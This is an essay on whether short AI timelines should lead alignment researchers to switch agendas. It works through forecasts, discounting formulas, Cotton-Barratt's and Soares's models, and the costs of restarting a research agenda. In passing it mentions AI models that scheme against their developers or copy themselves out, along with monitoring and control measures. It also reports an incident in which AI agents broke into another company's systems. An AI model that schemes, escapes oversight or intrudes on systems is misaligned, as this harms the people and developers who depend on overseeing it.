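# How short AI timelines affect switching between alignment research agendas

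## What timelines, agendas and churn mean

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. The problem is fairly mild for a chatbot that flatters its users, but much harder for a system more capable than its supervisors, who may be unable to check its work. Researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits take different approaches. Some try to read a neural network's reasoning from its internal activations (interpretability). Others design ways for people to supervise work they could not do themselves (scalable oversight), or build monitoring that would limit the damage if a system turned out to have bad goals (AI control). A smaller group works on the mathematics of goal-directed agents.

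A research agenda is a line of work with a stated problem, an approach, and a sequence of results meant to build on each other. Alignment has many agendas, as most sciences do, but it is unusual in that many of its researchers believe they are working to a deadline that may be close.

The deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord offers some markers: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and those that would do so later are likely to be badly disrupted.

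A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. People usually quote one year from it, which is misleading. For example, Ord reproduces a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The distribution covers when AI will be as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. A timeline is short when much of the probability lies within a few years, but it can still have a very long tail, as Kokotajlo's does.

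A hypothetical example shows how the remaining terms relate. In late 2024, a researcher begins a five-year agenda on reading a model's goals from its internals. She plans to study small networks, build a theory from them, and then test the theory on the largest models. By late 2026, she has finished studying the small networks and written half the theory. Then a group of forecasters she trusts shortens its AI timelines by two years, and she leaves to join a team that builds monitors for AI coding agents.

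Her move from one agenda to another is a pivot. She spends the next six months learning the new team's code and literature and produces little, and this period is her ramp-up time. The monitoring team can use her software for handling activations but not her theory, so only part of her earlier progress, called the carry-over, still counts. The payoff time of a piece of work is the time from starting it until it can reduce risk. For the monitors it is 18 months, including ramp-up, while the old agenda needed three more years. Suppose another forecast appears in early 2028 and she moves again, leaving the monitors unfinished too. If many of her colleagues do the same, the field has churn, which means repeated pivots that leave agendas unfinished.

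It is unclear from the story whether she was right to go. A researcher who drops an approach because an experiment refuted it has done what scientists should do, so not every pivot is a loss.

### Three claims about short timelines

Arguments over a decision like hers tend to slide between three claims:

- Short timelines favour projects with a short payoff time.
- Short timelines favour frequent pivots.
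- Short timelines in fact cause churn in the alignment field.

A preference for quick projects does not by itself lead to frequent pivots. Suppose a researcher knew she had exactly two years. She should clearly pick a project that produces results within that time. But a pivot with six months of ramp-up would take a quarter of her remaining time, compared with one fortieth for a researcher with 20 years. Taken alone, then, a short deadline makes switching harder to justify. New information might justify frequent pivots, such as repeated changes in a forecast or a new model that makes last year's problem obsolete, but it can arrive often under long timelines too.

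Churn concerns what researchers do, not what they have reason to do, so only evidence about behaviour can settle questions about it. Even a proof that quick projects are best would not show whether anyone had acted on it. A list of abandoned agendas does not by itself show that timelines caused researchers to abandon them, because agendas also end when a grant runs out, a supervisor changes jobs, or the topic goes out of fashion.

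### Forecasts in late 2026

How short timelines are depends largely on which event people are forecasting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several events that "timelines" can refer to, including the first system with a particular capability, the moment when AI takes over AI research, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The last is arguably the real deadline for alignment work, but most published forecasts are about capabilities, which are easier to define.

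The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed series of timeline updates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came out in April, followed by revisions in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The institute runs a panel called LEAP, which *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes as a three-year repeated survey of AI experts, the public, and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the latest survey,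 which had 1,580 respondents and a response rate of about 10%.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April; Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 |
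| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI): better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | If it arrives before 2100: expert median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065; superforecaster median 2047 |
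| AI Impacts, via Portfolio.hu, answers from December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio.hu, answers from December 2024 | Machines could automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

The two AI Impacts dates come from a single survey. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by 56 years, and the survey's authors are unsure why. Comparing two timelines may therefore tell us little unless we also compare their definitions.

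Still, definitions do not explain the whole spread, because forecasters also disagree about what will happen. Top-expert-dominating AI is a higher bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, but Lifland and colleagues expect it about twenty years sooner. However, AI Futures' August dates are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, and its 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

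It helps to see how such a date comes about. The simplest version of the August model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, guessed that an automated coder would correspond to 20x, and assumed that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so the automated coder arrives around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, a figure the August update derives from staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic, the answer is November 2027. Small changes in an uncertain input move the date by half a year. (Kokotajlo and Lifland had already moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, as FutureSearch notes.)

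The November revision came mostly from one new source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, and its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) summarises the result: Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. In August, even the most aggressive model-based forecast by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of that size by November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration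 compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

This certainly deserves some weight, but less than its alarmed tone might suggest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the central estimate largely on trust. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. Mowshowitz, who thinks the revision points in the right direction, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the consensus among people worried about extreme risks is still that these are more likely a few years away than a few months.

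Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real research work than the influential extrapolations imply, and that the gap is widening. Naam and METR could both be right, because their data come from different companies and METR's speed-up is on well-specified tasks, while Naam looks at messy ones.

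Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's 2050 is too late, but it gives little indication of how much too late, since a forecaster can misjudge the next 18 months and still be roughly right about the next 25 years.

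### The basic formula

The simplest way to bring a timeline to bear on a choice of project is to multiply the project's value if finished in time by the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by its payoff time:

expected value = V × P(T > t)

Here V is the project's value if it is finished in time, T is the unknown date of transformative AI, and t is the date the project pays off. Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so he values the book at 80% of what he otherwise would.

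Other forecasts give very different discounts. If the deadline is the arrival of an automated coder, Halstead's August figures imply that a project that pays off in January 2030 keeps 40% of its value and one that pays off in January 2035 keeps 20%, so the slower project has to be worth twice as much before discounting to match the faster one. This deadline is harsh, since an automated coder falls short of transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Their forecast therefore puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%, so a project that pays off as late as 2039 still keeps about 80% of its value.

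The researcher who left for the monitoring team had three more years of work to do on her old agenda, while the monitors need 18 months. The two years she had already spent matter here only because they shortened the remaining work. Suppose her earlier timeline gave a 15% chance of transformative AI within 18 months and 30% within three years, and her new one gives 40% and 60%. Under the earlier timeline, the old agenda keeps 70% of its value and the monitors keep 85%, so she should move if the finished monitors would be worth more than about 82% of the finished agenda. Under the new timeline, the old agenda keeps 40% and the monitors keep 60%, so the threshold drops to 67%.

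That change is smaller than such a dramatic forecast might suggest. It affects her decision only if the monitors are worth between about two thirds and four fifths of what the old agenda would be worth if finished. Below that range she should stay under either forecast, and above it she should have left before the forecast changed.

The formula is a simplified starting point. It treats the payoff date as fixed, but extra people can sometimes bring it forward. How much sooner it can come depends on serial depth, which is the number and length of the stages that researchers must complete one after another, however many people help. Monitoring may be largely parallel work, so a funder can speed it up by paying for more people. In the old agenda, researchers had to understand small networks before they could form a theory, and form a theory before they could test it, so ten more people might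 not have saved a year.

It also gives success the same value whenever transformative AI arrives. Leverage is the expected effect of a given effort if a particular timeline turns out to be true, and there is no reason to think it is the same for every timeline. Ord points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which multiplies the effect of direct work today. He thinks that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

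And the formula gives an unfinished agenda no value at all. That is wrong if handover is possible, meaning that researchers could give a partly developed agenda to AI systems that continue the research. Let h be the share of an agenda's value that survives when transformative AI arrives before the work is done. The expected value becomes

V × [P(T > t) + h × P(T ≤ t)]

For the old agenda under the new timeline, the term in brackets is 0.4 + 0.6h. If h were one third, the term would be 0.6, the same as the monitors' value with no handover.

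## The case for work that pays off quickly

Much of the case for quick work is that a year of research may do more good if transformative AI is close, though the basic formula treats its value as fixed. Researchers would see more clearly what they are dealing with, and fewer other people would have time to help. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out most of this reasoning in 2014 and 2015, when most experts still expected human-level AI to be decades away.

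### Ord's argument for waiting

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* asks when a given amount of work does most to prevent a catastrophe such as human extinction. For technical research, he mostly answered "later", because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to judge what work will help against it. He called this nearsightedness. He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then discover that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

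But some kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting means finding out which direction a field should take and moving it there, and a correction is worth more the sooner it comes. Self-improvement covers education, better management and anything else that lastingly increases what a person or organisation can do. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by raising money or recruiting. Ord suggested that one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore wanted people to put more of the next decade into these three activities and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or win the field some academic respect. He also thought that research with a lot of serial depth might need an early start, but he was least certain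 of this.

Ord's advice depended heavily on the dates. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. If recruiting makes a movement grow by 20% a year, one hour of recruits' work grows to about 95 hours after 25 years, close to Ord's hundred, but to only 1.7 hours after three years. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem on a short timeline. A researcher who expects transformative AI in 2029 can experiment on systems that probably resemble the ones she is worried about, which nobody could do in 2014. So someone who accepts Ord's framework but has a three-year timeline should now do much of the direct research that he told people to postpone. The case for course setting weakens less than the case for growth, because a correction can start to help within months.

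### Why early scenarios get less work

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave another reason to favor work that pays off quickly, which applies even if AI is probably far off. We are unsure when AI will arrive. If it arrives soon, only the people working on safety now will have had time to help, so each will have contributed a larger share of the total than if it arrives late, after many more people have joined the work.

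A larger share means a larger effect only if extra work has diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt derives diminishing returns from our uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Suppose that making AI safe could take anything from 100 to a million researcher-years, and that the true figure is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold bands in that range. A field that puts in 1,000 researcher-years before AI arrives has covered one band, so it has a 25% chance of success. With 10,000 researcher-years, the chance is 50%. An extra 100 researcher-years would raise the chance of success by about one percentage point in the first case, but by only about a tenth of a point in the second.

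The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work done, so the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/(total work). The constant of proportionality depends on how many orders of magnitude our uncertainty about the problem's difficulty spans. Cotton-Barratt leaves this constant out of his main comparison because it varies little between problems. If the uncertainty spanned six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for another, their constants would differ by only a factor of two.

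His comparison is between S, the problem of making AI safe if it comes soon, and L, the same problem if it comes later. "Soon" meant within 20 years of 2015, and "later" meant the five decades or so after that. Four quantities enter for each problem:

- p is the probability that we will face it.
- n is how relevant a unit of today's work will be to it, allowing for nearsightedness.
- r is the total relevant work that everyone will have done on it by the time AI arrives.
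- h is the work that people have done on it already.

In what can be called the direct-value model, work today has no effect on how much other people do. The value of a little extra work on S, divided by the value of the same amount on L, is then

[p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

The last ratio has L on top because extra work is worth less when the total is larger. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the ratios from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. By the median estimates, AI was about a fifth as likely to come soon as later, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon problem, and the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. This gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though AI would probably come later.

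That figure may be too high. Since nobody knows r, the calculation should use the average of 1/r rather than one over the average of r. If a problem is equally likely to receive 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, the average is 5,500, but extra work is worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be about 1,800. The total for the later problem is presumably harder to guess, so this correction probably raises the estimated value of later work more.

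The growth model drops the assumption that today's work has no effect on future work and goes to the opposite extreme. Work on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the work people have already done, so a 1% increase in the total today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever that is, and r drops out. A unit of work now matters more on the problem with less work behind it, because it is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The ratio becomes

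[p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

With the median estimates this is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the later problem is worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The geometric mean of their results favours soon work by a factor of about 1.5, which is a small advantage given where the numbers came from.

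The estimates came from very few people. There were eight estimates of the probability ratio, made after a discussion, and five of each other quantity, made without one. They ranged from 0.17 to 1.7 for p, 0.5 to 3 for n, 1.4 to 30 for r, and 1 to 10 for h. Multiplying all the lowest figures in the direct-value model gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt noted that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion, and that the conclusion depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. He claimed only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the models weakly supported giving more attention to AI coming soon.

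Cotton-Barratt's "soon" is also easy to misread. It covered the twenty years from 2015 to 2035, so a researcher who took his advice could have finished a ten-year agenda with a decade to spare. He was mainly arguing for direct research over building up the field, and his example of direct research was the value-loading problem (how to give an AI the right values), which is not a quick project. His paper supports choosing projects of a year or two only if "soon" means within a few years.

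### The models with present-day odds

The example below shows what happens when it does. Only the odds come from recent forecasts. The other inputs are old estimates or rough guesses.

The figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a probability of about 20% that AGI arrives by 2039 ("soon") and about 40% that it arrives between then and 2065 ("later"), a ratio of 0.5. Halstead's August forecast for an automated coder gives 60% for soon, meaning before January 2030, and 20% for later, meaning the five years after that, a ratio of 3. If the field works at a steady rate, and not counting what it has already done, it will have done about four times as much work by the middle of the later window as by the middle of the soon window, on either forecast. The calculation also keeps the old median of 1.5 for relevance and assumes that the two problems have received equal work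 so far.

| Source of the odds | p ratio | n ratio | r ratio | Direct-value model | h ratio | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's medians, 2015 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Halstead, automated coder | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 18 | 1 | 3 |

(Figures above 1 favour soon work.)

Using the experts' probabilities, the models' results have changed little since 2015. The direct-value model still favours work that pays off soon by about three to one, and the growth model still favours work that pays off later. But "soon" here means by 2039, which leaves time for most long agendas.

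Halstead's odds make a much stronger case for soon work. Under the direct-value model, they would favour it by 4.5 to 1 even if both problems were going to receive the same total effort, because they make the soon scenario more likely. The growth model also favours soon work, but less securely. Its ratio falls from 3 to 1 if soon work has already had three times as much effort as later work, which is plausible given how much alignment research now uses current language models. The odds can also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's revision in early 2026 brought his median forward by more than a year.

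### What people with short timelines would do first

People who expect AGI within a few years have used this kind of reasoning to list priorities. One of the more detailed lists is in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) by Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He imagined a company that is sure it will build AGI by 2027 and refuses to delay by more than three months. He assumed that so little time would allow better versions of existing tools, but no major breakthroughs in interpretability or scalable oversight.

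At a minimum, he wants the company to secure its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that nobody can steal them and the model cannot copy itself out. He also wants assurance that the first AI to speed up alignment research substantially is not scheming (secretly working against its developers) in a way they can neither detect nor stop. Most of his top priorities follow from this:

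- keep AI systems reasoning in text that people can read and that reflects their real reasons, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses
- monitor both the reasoning and the actions
- develop control methods that would still work if the reasoning became unreadable
- study when and why models scheme, and build evaluations to check all of the above

People could improve most of this work by trial and error, without waiting for a discovery. Hobbhahn thought, for example, that companies could run thousands of simple detectors on a model's internal activations at almost no extra cost, but that nobody had tried hard to make them work. He wanted each company to have a full team that only builds and checks monitors.

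He put fundamental research on interpretability and scalable oversight in a lower layer, because "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet" on a short timeline. He still asked researchers to continue that work and to try applying today's methods to their eventual uses, such as by building the best possible bad-behaviour detector for a frontier model from current interpretability tools. He also wondered whether researchers should write a hundred project proposals for future AI systems to carry out. An interpretability researcher could follow most of this advice by changing what she tests her methods on, without leaving her agenda.

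Even this plan includes slow work. Hobbhahn pointed out that some security measures a company will need when AI automates its research may take several years to develop. They may not feel urgent yet, but they will be ready in time only if someone starts early. A short deadline can therefore be a reason to start a long project now, if nothing quicker would achieve the same thing.

Hobbhahn described the post as low-effort and hoped that AI companies already had much better plans, so it is best read as a considered guess about priorities. One commenter noted that the ranking depends on governments not reacting in time. A plan that counted on governments to react would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior policymakers and preparations for an emergency, and would put much less emphasis on technical tools. Two people with the same timeline but different expectations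 of governments could therefore disagree about nearly every item on the list.

Nikola Jurkovic gave similar advice in late 2024, when his median estimate for AGI was three years away. He told people to concentrate on what had to happen before AGI, since AGI could do the rest, and to skip preparatory steps where they could. He said someone planning to spend a year at an irrelevant company for the credentials should consider applying to an AGI company straight away. He discounted projects that would pay off only on longer timelines, without ruling them out. He also told researchers outside the companies to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that a company would use it. The basic formula leaves out this discount, which can easily matter more than the date AGI arrives. A project with a 90% chance of finishing in time but a 10% chance of adoption keeps only 9% of its value.

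His later advice is much more drastic. In a 2026 post, Jurkovic put his median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, and asked for work that pays off within 6 to 12 months. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are not doing such work and should probably switch to persuading AI companies or California's government to slow or pause AI development. Another option he gives them is to lobby the federal government if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. For technical people outside the companies, he favours measuring AI progress, the automation of AI research and the use of computing power, to lay the groundwork for a pause. He also favours investigating incidents and misalignment from inside the companies. A three-year project to develop a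 theory of how networks represent goals would clearly take too long by this standard.

Other recent appeals ask people to leave their current work. In October, Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours wrote a piece for staff at AI companies, which appears in the organisation's *Archive* (2026). He asks whether their current project is their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) or to stop it going badly, and urges them to "move immediately" if it isn't. His colleague Luisa Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, addresses people in other fields, including some who are saving children's lives. She used to hedge when they asked whether to switch to AI safety, but no longer does because she thinks a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, though she adds that there may be more time.

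Work that pays off quickly doesn't have to be research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that works on AI control. He put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if the world keeps trying about as hard as it does today to prevent it, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and Greenblatt has since lowered his estimate of the difference. If he is right about the direction, a researcher with two years might do more by getting people to adopt existing safety methods than by inventing a new one.

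Cotton-Barratt's models cannot capture this option well, since they treat the arrival date as something researchers can guess but not change, and some campaigners hope to change it. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to cooperate on pausing frontier AI research for a couple of years. Its reporter found the politics a bit like a fairy tale, which seems fair. But suppose a two-year pause began immediately. The researcher in the earlier example thought that transformative AI had a 40% chance of arriving within 18 months and a 60% chance within three years. After a two-year delay, it would arrive within three years only if it would otherwise have arrived within one, and the chance of that is at most 40%. Her old agenda would then keep at least 60% of its value, up from 40%, so quick political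 work, if it succeeded, would be a reason to continue slow research.

### Starting an agenda and leaving one

Apart from Wiblin's, little of this reasoning is about leaving an agenda already under way. Cotton-Barratt asked where a little extra work would do most good, and his models leave out ramp-up time, carry-over and experience. Suppose he is right that an hour spent on AI coming soon is worth 3.3 times an hour spent on AI coming later. If a researcher switches to work on AI coming soon and spends six months of the next year learning it, the advantage falls to about 1.65. If she is also twice as productive in a specialty she has worked on for years, it falls to about 0.8, and she should stay. On Halstead's odds, the same adjustments reduce the advantage from 18 to 4.5, and she should switch. Whether to switch therefore depends on the odds much more for researchers in the middle of an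 agenda than for people with nothing to give up.

A preference for quick work can be a reason to stay with an old agenda. If a five-year agenda has one year left and the alternative would take 18 months including ramp-up, staying is faster. Researchers who assume from reputation that theory is slow and monitoring is quick could easily abandon the project that would have finished sooner.

Whether work comes too late also depends on which deadline matters. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than a year, 50% less than four years, and 75% less than ten. By those estimates, a project that produces results three years after the first milestone still has at least an even chance of doing so before the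 second. This doesn't help Hobbhahn much, because he needs his monitors working before AI automates alignment research. It matters more for an agenda on aligning systems far beyond human ability, whose results might still be useful several years after the usual deadline in short-timeline plans.

The case for soon work weakens as more people act on it, because much of its advantage in the direct-value model comes from neglect, which shrinks as people join. With the 2015 medians, the advantage disappears once the later problem can expect only about three times as much total work as the soon problem, instead of ten times as much. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided soon scenarios because they would look silly if AI didn't arrive on time. Now that 80,000 Hours is urging anyone who can help to move within the year, social pressure may well favor soon scenarios, at least among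 people who follow such advice. Cotton-Barratt also suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for different arrival dates, which a field would lose if everyone in it made the same calculation and acted on it.

The case for work that pays off quickly is therefore strongest for people who have not yet committed to an agenda. A newcomer has no unfinished results to lose, and she must spend time learning whichever agenda she joins, so ramp-up time matters little to her choice unless one agenda takes much longer to learn than another. Similarly, a funder with unallocated money can support a new monitoring team without closing an old theory group.

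## The case for staying with research that must be done in sequence

The main reason to stay with a long agenda when forecasts get shorter is that some research takes a certain number of years however many people work on it. A field that works on something else during those years can't make up the time later by spending more money. A funder who closes a theory group and regrets it three years later may therefore be unable to undo the mistake.

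Ord explained serial depth with the example of a skyscraper. Builders have to put up the structure of one storey before starting the next, so they must allow time for every storey and may need to begin soon. He thought deep and novel research might also require a long series of steps that must be done in order. A field that postponed such research could try to catch up by hiring, but each extra person working in parallel would add less than the one before. At the least, he thought, a field should not save all its research for the last possible year.

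### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares illustrated this idea with numbers in 2022, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel in five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four chunks that each require 25 years of sequential work. Four people could do one chunk each and finish in 25 years, but 400 people would need just as long.

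Only a tenth of the labour is serial, but it takes 25 years, so the project can't finish sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. Anything that brings AGI two years closer makes the project fail, even if the field gets all 900 years of parallel work in exchange.

Soares was criticising people who advance AI capabilities and justify it by saying their work advances alignment even more. He thought they were using up serial time to gain parallel work, which was not the bottleneck. He was not writing about researchers who change agendas, but a pivot can use up serial time too. If one of the four researchers abandons her chunk after two years and her replacement has to start again, 24 years are left for a 25-year task, as if AGI had come two years closer.

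Soares suggested, as a rule of thumb, that research tends to be more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. Work that depends on finding the right concepts is more serial. He doubted that anyone could have produced Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry without retreating for a few years to rethink the basics. He also thought that technical fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows them well enough to see the problem and is young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will probably not be enough, however many people join. Soares has also claimed that alignment researchers do not "stack", which would mean that adding more of them to the same problem does little to speed it up.

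If he is right, the most urgent work may be the work that takes longest. A forum commenter measured urgency by the difference between the time available and the time needed. By this measure, bread due in an hour is more urgent than coffee due in 15 minutes if the baker must heat the oven now and the coffee takes only ten minutes to brew. When several tasks share a deadline, the longest is the most urgent. If transformative AI is 48 months away, an 18-month monitoring project can wait 30 months and still finish in time, while a 36-month theory project can wait only 12.

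This is a good rule for a field that has enough people for both projects, but it could mislead a researcher working alone. She would need 54 months to do both, and if she had exactly that long, either order would work. But she doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive. If it arrives in month 30, she will have finished one of the projects only if she began with the monitors.

### What a restart costs

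Soares's model has no restarts in it, but a simple version that does is easy to work out. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that an agenda needs 36 months of work in sequence and that transformative AI arrives in month 48. A group that restarts drops its approach and begins another that also needs 36 months. If it restarts in month s, and a share c of its progress carries over, it finishes in month

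36 + (1 − c) × s

The group can restart as late as month 12 and still finish in time if none of its progress carries over, or as late as month 24 if half does. A six-month ramp-up halves these limits to months 6 and 12.

Leaving ramp-up aside, if a group carries no work over between approaches, its finishing date depends on when it last restarted, not on how many times it has restarted. A group that tries three approaches in its first year and settles on a fourth in month 12 can finish at the same time as a group that restarted only once, in that same month. Changing direction often at the beginning therefore adds little delay. The table gives the finishing dates of groups that keep restarting every year.

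| Restarts | No carry-over | Half carries over | Three quarters carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 36 | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| Month 12 | Month 48 | Month 42 | Month 39 |
| Months 12 and 24 | Month 60 | Month 51 | Month 44 |
| Months 12, 24 and 36 | Month 72 | Month 62 | Month 51 |

When half of the progress carries over, the three restarts set the group back 6, 9 and 10.5 months. Each setback is larger than the one before because the group has more progress to lose. If the group restarted every year forever, it would never accumulate more than 24 months' worth of progress, so it would not finish a 36-month agenda even if transformative AI never arrived. If three quarters carried over, it would finish, but not until month 59.

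These limits apply to switches between long agendas. A group could leave for an 18-month monitoring project as late as month 30 and still finish the monitors, though nobody would then finish the theory. An agenda also doesn't necessarily restart when one researcher leaves. If a colleague takes over and needs six months to catch up, the agenda finishes in month 42, regardless of when the handover happens. Such a handover is more realistic for a body of code than for a half-formed theory, most of which may be in one person's head.

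The sharp cut-off at month 48 is artificial, because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Staying has the advantage over restarting only if it arrives after the original agenda would have finished but before the restarted one would have. If it arrives earlier, both fail, and if it arrives later, both succeed.

How likely that is depends on the timeline. A researcher one year into a 36-month agenda would finish in 24 months if she stayed and in 36 if she restarted with no carry-over. We can apply the two timelines from the earlier example (15% within 18 months and 30% within three years, or 40% and 60%), assuming that the probability rises evenly between those dates.

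Under the longer timeline, she has an 80% chance of finishing in time if she stays and 70% if she restarts, so the new agenda has to be about 14% more valuable to justify the switch. Under the shorter timeline, the chances are 53% and 40%, and the new agenda has to be a third more valuable. The shorter timeline therefore makes it harder to justify switching between two long agendas.

But a third is not a high bar, since Ord thought that nearsightedness could reduce the value of research by far more than that. A researcher with good evidence that her agenda is badly misdirected should restart under either timeline. Serial depth is a better reason to stay when the new agenda looks only slightly more promising than the old one.

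### How serial is alignment research?

The strength of this case depends on how long the sequence is, and estimates differ widely. Soares chose 25 years for a toy model, which he considered fast for the kind of conceptual progress he had in mind. Ord found timescales of a couple of years at most in examples from business. If an agenda needs two years in sequence and transformative AI is four years away, a group could discard all its work just before finishing and still have time to start again. The length of the sequence would then hardly matter to decisions about switching. Business projects are probably a poor guide to deep theory, since managers usually know roughly how to do them before they start. Famous breakthroughs may also be a poor guide, because most research doesn't require anyone to reinvent a field.

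One reader of Soares's post objected that his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. Engineering is much more parallel, the reader argued, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. The reader also doubted that we could identify the important serial work in advance, since we may need the results of parallel research to know where to direct serial work. A defender of Soares replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to do it even in principle, but that once somebody did, a huge number of engineers could help at once.

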